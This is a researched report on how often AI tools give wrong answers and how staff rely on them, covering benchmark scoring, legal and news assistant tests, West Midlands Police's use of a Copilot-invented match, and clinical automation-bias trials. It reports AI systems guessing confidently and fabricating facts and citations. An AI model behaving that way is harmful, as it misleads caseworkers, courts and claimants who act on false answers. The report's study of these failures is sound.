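Later training is supposed to teach models to admit when they don't know something. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compete, discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right therefore expects *p* points from guessing and none from declining, so guessing raises its expected score even when it has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong. The other, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

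Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and tell the model how much they cost. The instructions set a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t* / (1 − *t*) points. The expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* > *t*. At *t* = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3, and at 0.9 it costs 9. (The paper prints 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points by answering and should decline, while one that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2. The benefits agency's rule for reviewing claims had the same form.

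The scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two tools. These invented results are for 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score without penalty | Score with 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Tool B | 66 | 4 | 30 | 66 | 54 |

Tool A would lead most benchmarks, but Tool B is the better choice when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.9 points. The penalty should surely be higher than that for a caseworker who might refuse someone's benefit based on the answer.

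Access to documents reduces hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. They show that this incentive to guess exists, but not how much of the error in current models it explains. Developers also train models on people's judgements of the models' answers, which Kalai and colleagues accept has reduced some hallucinations, and developers don't have to optimise for public benchmarks.

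Stating a threshold also helps only if models follow it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 27B, an open model from Google. In 1,000 trials without a stated threshold, the model generally answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. Given a threshold, it declined more often as the threshold rose, but it gave its own confidence too little weight. When the threshold rose by 20 points, the model's confidence had to be about 30 points higher for it to remain as likely to answer. As the title of *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a paper on open models and stated scoring rules, suggests, a tool that often replies "I don't know" may not be doing so on the right questions.

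### Legal research tools

Lawyers were among the first professionals to buy tools that generate answers from documents. Sellers made large promises, such as LexisNexis's claim of "hallucination-free" legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) report what they describe as the first preregistered evaluation of such tools, in which they fixed the design before seeing the results. They tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters.

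Each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4, the general-purpose model used for comparison, hallucinated more often, so retrieval helped, but the tools still fell far short of the advertised standard. Even at 17%, a lawyer who asks six questions can expect about one hallucinated answer.

These figures are an early benchmark, not a guide to how the products perform in late 2026, since the companies have presumably replaced the underlying models. Better models should misread fewer passages, but they cannot make up for a court judgment that the search missed unless they detect the gap and either search again or decline to answer. Magesh and Surani also note that the sellers' claims are hard to assess because the systems are closed. A law firm sees the answer but usually not the rejected passages, so it may be unable to tell whether the search or the model caused an error.

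### News answers

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest test of AI answers to news questions. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Their journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025.

EBU (2025) found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, appeared in 31%, and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%. Since these two figures add up to 51%, at least 6% of answers must have had both.

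The 45% average combines very different results for different products. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, while the other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming each assistant answered the same number of questions. The EBU and BBC attribute much of this difference to sourcing, where Gemini had significant issues in 72% of answers and every other assistant had them in fewer than 25%. The 45% figure would have been a poor estimate of performance for any of the four.

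The assistants had improved. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that 51% of answers had significant issues in a BBC study from February 2025, and 37% in the later one. The 37% presumably covers only the part comparable with the BBC's earlier work, which would explain why it differs from the overall 45%. All four companies have since released newer models, so the current rates may well be lower. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from DW, a German broadcaster that took part, mentions that the EBU was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, which would suit products that change every few months.

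Broadcasters have a stake in these results because they compete with the assistants for readers and are pressing regulators to act. A journalist may also mark a missing credit to their own employer as serious when a reader would hardly notice it. This objection applies less to the accuracy figure of 20% than to the sourcing figure. But caseworkers and police officers need the source to check an answer, so bad sourcing matters more to them than to most news readers.

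### Counting errors in clinical summaries

Percentages from different fields are hard to compare because testers count different things. The legal tests counted answers, but a hospital might count errors per sentence in its summaries of patients' notes. Small error rates per sentence add up over a whole summary, as they do over the fields in a claimant's file. If 1% of sentences are wrong, independently of each other, about 26% of 30-sentence summaries contain at least one error.

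Measured accuracy also depends on whether testers weight errors by severity. In a simple count, a misspelt ward name and a missing penicillin allergy are one error each, so clinical testers need to grade errors by the harm they could do. They also need to check the notes for omissions.

### The football match that never took place

A police case from Birmingham shows how far one invented fact can spread. On 6 November 2025 the football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in the Europa League, with no visiting fans in the ground. The city's Safety Advisory Group, where the council, the police and others discuss event safety, had advised against admitting them, largely on the recommendation of West Midlands Police. In British policing, a gold commander sets the strategy for an event, a silver commander writes the tactical plan and bronze commanders carry out parts of it.

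Craig Guildford, then the force's chief constable, set out the sequence in a letter to Parliament (Guildford, 2026). On 5 September 2025, the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to research when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The results included a match against West Ham United that never took place. The silver commander received the results by email that day, and the match went into the commander's plan. On 17 September, the intelligence manager briefed the first gold meeting on it. A written report to the safety group, dated 23 October, described it as Maccabi's most recent UK match, by then with a date (9 November 2023) and a competition (the Europa Conference League).

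The false match was part of the evidence when the group reconsidered the ban and kept it, but it did not directly persuade the group to impose the ban in the first place. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives the preliminary findings of the chief inspector of constabulary, who oversees police standards. The group first advised the ban on 16 October, after an oral briefing that contained neither the match nor the other errors in the written report. After public criticism, it met again on 24 October with that report in front of it, for what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". Birmingham City Council's *Safety Advisory Group meetings regarding Aston Villa v Maccabi Tel Aviv* (2026) confirms that the group gave new advice that day. Cooke adds that the report's inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when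 they settled on their recommendation.

Other errors probably mattered more. The force based its view of Maccabi's fans mainly on disorder around a match in Amsterdam in November 2024, and the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that some of the key claims about that disorder also came from Copilot. The written report accused Maccabi fans of "throwing innocent members of the public into the river". Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one person had ended up in a canal, a Maccabi supporter who had apparently been pushed in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

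Not every error came from AI. The report gave the number of Dutch officers deployed in Amsterdam as 5,000, a figure that Guildford later called a "professional assumption". The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris.

### Where the checking failed

The simplest check would have been to look up Maccabi's past fixtures, which are public, but apparently nobody did so between 5 September and 24 October. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) is investigating five people, including Guildford. One is a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings (IOPC, 2026). The investigators have not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

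Once the match was in the silver commander's plan, it presumably looked like the force's own intelligence. The force had a unit that could have checked it, but Cooke found that some material in the written report had bypassed the intelligence structure, and that the bronze commander for intelligence had not helped prepare the report. He also concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief, had influenced the force's assessments of Maccabi's fans.

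The safety group had the next chance to check the claims. On 9 October its chair asked for a clearer rationale, and the gold commander's reply the next day contained some of the AI-derived claims about Amsterdam. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that the group did not challenge the police enough, given that the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. That criticism is fair about Amsterdam, but an advisory group can hardly check every sentence of a police report, and its members would take a detail such as a past fixture on trust.

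Guildford then gave MPs the wrong explanation twice. On 1 December he attributed the match to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he said that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. He learned of the Copilot search three days later. The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, because staff had used Copilot without authorisation and had not told him at first. It still criticised his lack of "professional curiosity". If the original email had been kept with the claim and marked as an unchecked Copilot answer, he could have given the right explanation in December.

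Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work. The ban may achieve little, because the staff who used Copilot already lacked permission. The inspectorate's final report, published in September, recommends quality checks on AI-assisted intelligence. It also recommends that members of safety groups declare their use of AI and have a person verify its output. Checking each claim against its source would have caught the errors about both the West Ham match and the 5,000 officers, while a ban on AI would have prevented only the first.

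### Do benchmarks predict an office's error rate?

An organisation cannot learn its own error rate from a public benchmark, partly because its questions differ from the benchmark's. For example, a tool might get 2% of simple lookups wrong and 30% of questions that combine several rules. Its error rate would be 4.8% on a benchmark with nine lookups for every multi-rule question, but 16% in an office that asks equal numbers of both. The office's documents may also be messier than the benchmark's, and its search software may be worse.

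Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Kalai and colleagues say that the penalty for a wrong answer should ideally reflect that harm, but that this is impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the application and the users. This is easier in a single office, where staff know roughly how the harm from a wrong answer about eligibility compares with spending five minutes checking the rulebook, and can set the penalty accordingly.

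General benchmarks are useful for drawing up a shortlist, because a model that reads and reasons badly will probably do badly with a benefits rulebook. Models can differ even on simple tasks. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts letters reliably. But if a benchmark scores a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", an office that buys the top-ranked tool may get one that guesses more.

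### Testing on the office's own questions

A useful local test starts with real questions from recent work, in the staff's own words. The office should add questions whose answers are not in the documents, questions about rules that changed last month, and questions with a false premise, such as one about an amendment that never existed. Someone who knows the rules writes the correct answers before anyone sees the tool's answers, because otherwise a fluent reply may too easily persuade whoever marks them.

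Markers then record whether each answer is right, wrong or a refusal, whether each citation supports its sentence, whether the source is current and how serious any error is. Saving the passages that the search returned helps to trace the cause of wrong answers. If the right passage is missing, the office should fix the search or the documents, and if it is there and the answer is still wrong, the problem lies with the model or its instructions.

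To measure what a summary omits, the marker has to read the whole file first, which is slow. Two people should mark some of the same cases separately. The gap between the results of the two checks of the Home Office's asylum summaries may partly reflect differences between markers.

The sample does not need to be very large. If 10 of 200 answers are seriously wrong, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. That is precise enough to reject a bad tool but not to choose between two good ones. Even if a tool answers 100 test questions without an error, its true error rate could still be about 3%, which would mean 300 wrong answers in an office that asks 10,000 questions a year.

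The office also has to repeat the test, because a provider can replace the model behind the same chat window at any time. Reusing the old questions makes the results comparable, but the office should keep some of them secret from the provider, which might otherwise tune the tool to them. The office also has to update the answer key when a rule changes. Otherwise the test will mark correct answers wrong and reward a tool that still uses the old rule.

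## How people use what the tool tells them

Testing a tool on the office's own questions shows how often it is wrong, but the result of a claim also depends on the caseworker, who may ignore a correct answer or reject a wrong one. Researchers usually study this by asking people to judge a case on their own, then showing them the tool's output and letting them change their minds.

### Switching and holding firm

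If the person and the tool agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the tool, so the informative cases are the disagreements. Following Schemmer and colleagues, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, distinguish four outcomes. When only the tool is right, a person who switches relies on it correctly, and a person who keeps the wrong answer under-relies on it. When only the person is right, holding firm is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. Two rates follow:

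switching rate = correct switches / cases where only the tool is right

holding rate = correct answers kept / cases where only the person is right

An ideal user scores 1 on both measures. Someone who always follows the tool's advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

Suppose caseworkers judge whether claims contain an overpayment and disagree with the tool on 100 of them. The tool is right on 60 of these claims and the caseworkers are right on the other 40.

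| | Only the tool is right | Only the caseworker is right |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker switches | 45 | 20 |
| Caseworker holds firm | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

The switching rate is 45 / 60 = 0.75 and the holding rate is 20 / 40 = 0.5. The caseworkers make 45 + 20 = 65 correct decisions, compared with 40 on their own. But they also get 20 claims wrong that they had judged correctly before they saw the tool's answer, and the better average does not help those claimants.

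In this example the caseworkers also beat the tool, which was right about 60 of the claims. That depends on how good the tool is. Let *t* be the share of disagreements in which the tool is right, *s* the switching rate and *h* the holding rate. The share of correct final decisions is

*s* × *t* + *h* × (1 − *t*).

The caseworkers' share of correct decisions with the tool is higher than *t*, the tool's own share, only when *t* < *h* / (*h* + 1 − *s*), a threshold of two-thirds here. It is higher than their unaided share only when *t* is above 0.4. If the provider improved the tool so that it was right in 80 of the 100 disagreements, and the caseworkers behaved as before, they would make 70 correct decisions, five more than before but ten fewer than if they had copied the tool every time.

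### Automation bias before language models

Much of the early evidence comes from simulated control rooms. In experiments in Berlin, participants supervised the life-support system of an imaginary space capsule while an automated aid diagnosed faults. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that 21% of participants in one earlier study and 75% in another followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong. Most of them had not opened all the readings that would have exposed the mistake, although opening each one took only a mouse click.

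Experiments by Manzey and colleagues suggest that opening the readings isn't always enough. Some people saw information that contradicted the aid and discounted it, while others looked at it without taking it in. So a log entry showing that a caseworker opened page 87 of the file does not prove that they noticed what was on it.

Another 18 experiments, mostly with students, compared tools that do more of a task with tools that do less. More automation generally went with better performance while the tools worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match) and worse performance when they broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). In the six experiments that compared tools for analysing information with tools that also chose an action, the average correlations were stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90. These averages are rough because they reflect which differences were statistically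 significant but not how large they were.

This gives some support to lighter rules for information tools. However, a wrong summary is harder to notice than a breakdown because it looks like any other summary. Manzey and colleagues tested 56 engineering students with three aids and found automation bias whether the aid only diagnosed the fault or also planned and carried out the repair.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a tool's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was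 wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

### Faulty scores on a child welfare hotline

Experiments like these don't show what trained staff do when a real child or claimant is involved. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to study this. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from records such as earlier contacts with welfare services. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, an investigation was "mandatory", and staff could decline it only with a supervisor's approval.

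The software supplied some wrong inputs, often zeros, so some calls received the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with staff's decisions. Staff investigated 66% of all calls that the software marked as mandatory, but 57% of those it marked by mistake. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigations into the calls scored too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% for the rest of that band.

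This is strong evidence that staff can notice when a score understates a risk, but the evidence that they reject false alarms is weaker. They still investigated most of the wrongly marked calls, compared with about 45% of calls overall, and they hardly reacted to overstated scores outside the top band. Many of the errors were small, so a wrongly marked call may still have deserved attention.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test what made the difference, but they suggest two likely causes. Staff could still open the underlying records, which showed the correct history, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. A caseworker who reads only the two-page summary does not see those records, and one who joined last year may have learned the job with the tool already in use.

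### Doctors with language models

Doctors have taken part in most of the recent randomised trials. In an early one, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors GPT-4 alongside their usual resources and others only the usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score among the 50 participants was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Access to GPT-4 therefore helped the doctors very little even though it scored higher than they did, which suggests under-reliance. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial with 92 doctors, GPT-4 modestly improved treatment decisions.

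Results have remained mixed in the several model generations since GPT-4. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use. Doctors who used it were no more accurate at diagnosing rheumatic diseases, but they spent less time on each case.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) found a larger benefit. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in about 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without. The comparison favours the tool because the unassisted doctors could not look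 anything up. One of the researchers is also affiliated with the company that makes the tool.

The same experiment shows why over-reliance is easy to exaggerate. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it submitted the same wrong diagnosis in 56% of cases, compared with 39% for doctors who could not see it. The tool could have caused only the 17-point difference, and with so few doctors, that difference might be due to chance.

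*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on reliance. Ten of them used an older method that counts over-reliance every time a person accepts a wrong answer from the AI, even if the person would have made the same error alone.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that measured the effect of wrong advice on doctors' diagnoses. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, and the others scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

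That average includes the three cases where both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

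In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured how often doctors accepted a language model's correct advice and rejected its wrong advice. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, saw the model's answer with its sources, and could then revise their own. Across 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. When only the model was right, they switched to its answer in 110 of 171 decisions (64%). When only they were right, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 (65%), but did so much less often if they thought a citation supported the model's wrong answer.

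These counts imply that the model alone was right about 87.5% of the time. The doctors' accuracy rose 12 percentage points when they used the model but was still about five points below the model's. No comparison group reconsidered its answers without the model, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering.

Evidence from real patients is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. In an analysis of the doctors' clinical notes, those written with the chatbot's help were barely distinguishable from those written without it, so the doctors were probably not copying its assessments wholesale. This doesn't show what they would have done with a seriously wrong assessment, and it also suggests that the correct ones did little to change their decisions.

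### When two heads are worse than the better one

The doctors who improved but still fell short of their tool fit a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. It expressed the differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. On average, people and AI together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

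The benefit of combining people and AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI. In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people classified bird photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. For spotting fake hotel reviews, people reached 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the tool. If so, the people classifying birds usually kept their correct answers when the AI was wrong, while those judging hotel reviews could not tell which of their doubts were justified.

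Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. The same researchers' update on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), published in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026, covers 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI did 0.53 better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the better of the two. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. Still, the results closely resemble those of 2024.

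Better models have therefore not removed the problem, and they probably won't on their own. A better tool usually raises the number of correct decisions, as it did for the caseworkers, but unless people also become more willing to change their answers to match the tool's, they will reject more correct answers. Chanda and colleagues used Llama-4 Scout, an open model, in their experiment with doctors. The same software scored 93% with GPT-5 on a larger set of similar questions, so doctors using that model would have had more correct advice to benefit from or reject.

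### Lopsided tools and neglected base rates

A tool can also influence how people judge cases before they see its answer. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 British adults, mostly without medical expertise, to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue. The researchers told them that colds are very common and that dengue, a tropical disease, is very rare in Europe. The study tested for base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is.

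Each participant judged 60 patients with each of two tools. One was trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases. The other was trained on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue, a fault known as class imbalance, and it diagnosed dengue far too often. The researchers chose the patients so that both tools were wrong exactly half the time.

The average switching rate fell from 0.55 with the balanced tool to 0.12 with the lopsided one, while the holding rate rose from 0.58 to 0.75. Participants apparently noticed that something was wrong with the lopsided tool and stopped relying on it, even when it was right.

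Yet the lopsided tool's advice still made them more likely to choose dengue, and as the session went on they chose it more often even before they saw the advice. With the balanced tool, they chose dengue less often over time. The researchers added this analysis of trends after registering their plan, and a short online exercise with a tool that is wrong half the time is quite different from office work. But if the effect is real, a caseworker who spends a year with a score that flags freelancers too often may start to suspect freelancers without looking at the score.

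### Workload, rare errors and lost skill

Checking a tool's output takes time, and the better the tool, the less often a check finds a fault. Suppose fully checking one of the Home Office's asylum summaries takes 23 minutes, the average time a summary saves. If 9% of summaries are faulty, staff find one fault for about every four hours of checking. If 1% are faulty, they need about 38 hours. Even a diligent caseworker with no misplaced faith in computers has good reason to stop checking long before then when there is a queue of claims.

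De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research that links time pressure and complex tasks to more over-reliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. A summary of a 140-page file is hard to verify, so caseworkers are least likely to check the summaries that save them the most reading.

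Most experiments provide little evidence about rare errors, because researchers need enough mistakes to measure. The doctors in Pakistan saw wrong advice in half their cases and the radiologists in almost a third, and an office would stop using a tool that was wrong that often. People who encounter an error once a month probably catch a smaller share of errors than people who encounter one every hour, so experiments may overstate how alert staff will be.

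A more reliable tool can reduce mistakes even if staff become much less vigilant. If a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and staff catch half the errors, 5% of cases go wrong. If a better tool is wrong in 2% of cases and staff catch only a fifth of the errors, 1.6% go wrong. The exception is an error that affects many cases at once, such as a bad update to the rulebook search. A good tool can then do more harm than a poor one, because staff are less likely to notice the error.

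People need the skill to judge a case themselves to have good reasons for standing by their own view when a tool disagrees. The main worry is lack of practice. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites a review that describes loss of skill as a gradual, long-term risk, since doctors who rely on these systems have fewer chances to practise diagnosis. Trainees may never acquire the skill. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that a model can improve a trainee's immediate performance while making them less likely to form their own hypotheses.

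These warnings are plausible, but they rest more on reasoning and short experiments than on studies that measured the same people over several years. Vaccaro and colleagues say their pooled results do not show how working with AI affects skill in the long run. Also, not every skill is worth keeping. A caseworker can forget how to search a paper rulebook without much harm, but one who can no longer tell whether a medical report supports a claim cannot check the summary.

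### Changing the way people work

One remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the tool's. The caseworker would note whether a claim looks correct before opening the overpayment score. This stops the score from shaping the first reading of the file. It also gives the agency the initial judgements it needs to calculate the switching and holding rates.

Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", or designs that make people think before they accept an answer, among the methods that have improved reliance. The evidence is limited, since 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed mainly used laypeople or crowd workers. Having people judge first also doesn't fully solve the problem. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment always answered first, but they still abandoned about a third of the correct answers that the model contradicted. They also kept their wrong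 answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where only the model was right, perhaps because people dislike changing a view once they have written it down.

The procedure also takes time. It adds a minute or two when the tool gives a score, but it makes little sense for a summary, because a caseworker who has read the whole file no longer needs one. An agency could instead ask staff to read a random tenth of the files in full before opening the summaries. That would keep their skills in use and show what the summaries leave out.

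Training is the remedy that organisations reach for most readily. The trial in Pakistan is discouraging, since 20 hours of it did not protect doctors from planted errors. But every participant had the training, so the trial can't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained doctors advice from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in half the cases. Those who also saw accuracy ratings scored 7.6 points higher, so training had left room for improvement. (Written explanations look less promising as a safeguard: in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice about 40% of the time with or without them.)

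Experience in training seems to matter more than what people are told. In the space capsule studies, participants who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them. Manzey and colleagues later found that a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did. An agency could therefore let new staff work through real files with summaries that omit something important, and tell them afterwards what they missed.

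The agency can also plant test cases in daily work by occasionally giving staff an output it knows to be wrong and recording whether they notice. If the real error rate is 1% and the agency plants errors in another 2% of cases, staff encounter errors three times as often, so checking is useful three times as often. The test cases also let the agency estimate its holding rate, the share of wrong outputs that staff catch. If staff catch 20 of 40 planted errors, the estimate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 65%.

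The evidence for planted errors comes mostly from simulations with students, so an agency would have to test the method before relying on it. It should plant the errors in copies of closed claims, or make sure someone removes them before a decision goes out. Planted errors could also make staff too suspicious of the tool, as the lopsided dengue tool did. To detect that, the agency should also track the switching rate and include test cases in which the tool is right and the obvious answer is wrong.

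A more radical change is to divide the task between the person and the AI. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in studies that did this, though those studies also differed from the rest in other ways. For the disability claim, the tool might extract dates and earnings while the caseworker reads the medical evidence. The caseworker would then have fewer outputs to second-guess and would keep practising the part that requires judgement.

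### Overriding a more accurate tool

If a tool is more accurate than the people who use it, letting them overrule it can make decisions worse. The pooled experiments support this, and so do Chanda and colleagues' counts. In the 92 decisions where a doctor declined to follow the model and one of the two was right, the doctor was right 31 times, so about two in three of these overrides were mistakes. Some people conclude from such results that the tool should make the decision. A milder proposal is to keep a human decision maker but make the tool's answer the default.

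De-Arteaga and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from Allegheny County. Any software can develop a fault, and staff who were free to disagree with the tool limited the damage. They also had reasons to disagree that the model could not include, such as what the caller had just said or whether the family had recently been through an investigation. So someone could accept the predicted risk and still reasonably decline to investigate.

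Whether people should override a tool depends on who is right more often in the cases where they override it, not on the tool's overall accuracy. A tool that is right about 95% of all claims may be wrong about nearly every claim whose file contains the pay record of someone else with the same name. A caseworker who spots the wrong name should overrule the tool without hesitation. A feeling that the claimant seems honest is a much weaker reason to overrule a well-tested score, especially since people tend to be worse than statistical models at forecasting.

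This favours letting staff override the tool, which many legal rules require anyway, but asking them to name the fact that the tool missed or got wrong. The agency could then review a sample of overrides to see which kinds of reason turn out to be good. Having to write down reasons may deter a busy caseworker who has a sound objection, so the form should be short. An extra step does not necessarily stop staff from disagreeing with the tool. In Allegheny County, staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline mandatory investigations, and they still declined about a third of them.

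## What the tool tells its user about sources and uncertainty

Staff can identify a fact the tool got wrong only if they have something to check its output against. Providers can supply this in documents about the tool as a whole, such as a manual that gives its error rate, or in information shown with each output, such as a probability or a link to a page. The agency can learn from a manual that the overpayment score performs poorly for freelancers, but the caseworker needs a link to the pay record in a claimant's file to discover that it belongs to someone else. That link wouldn't show that the model was trained only on data from salaried employees.

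### Instructions for use under Article 13

The EU's AI Act requires providers to supply instructions with every high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must be concise, complete, correct, clear and understandable to deployers. They must include the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy and the metrics used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Providers must also describe the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The instructions must also cover practical matters such as human oversight measures, changes the provider has already planned, required maintenance and, where relevant, how to read the system's logs.

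Some of the most useful items are conditional. Providers must give results for particular groups of people, and specifications for the input data, only "when appropriate", and information that helps deployers interpret an output only "where applicable". Article 13 defines neither phrase, so the provider of the overpayment score might argue that separate results for freelancers are not appropriate. The duty to disclose circumstances that affect accuracy probably covers this case, since a provider that trained its model only on salaried employees can foresee errors for everyone else.

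Article 13 also requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly, but it doesn't require the system to give a probability, an explanation or a link to a source. The instructions go to the agency, and Article 13 doesn't require the agency to show them to the caseworker. If the two-page file summary is exempt from the high-risk rules, its provider doesn't have to write these instructions.

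### The American model cards and their repeal

US rules on health software were more detailed. In late 2023 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, finalised the HTI-1 rule, which required developers of certified electronic health records to disclose 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in such records. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the definition of a predictive tool covers technology that supports decisions using relationships learned from training or example data. A sepsis score is a typical case.

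The disclosures, often called model cards, became compulsory in January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, lists their contents: who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performed, and the plan for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's programmes for sharing health data, so most use it.

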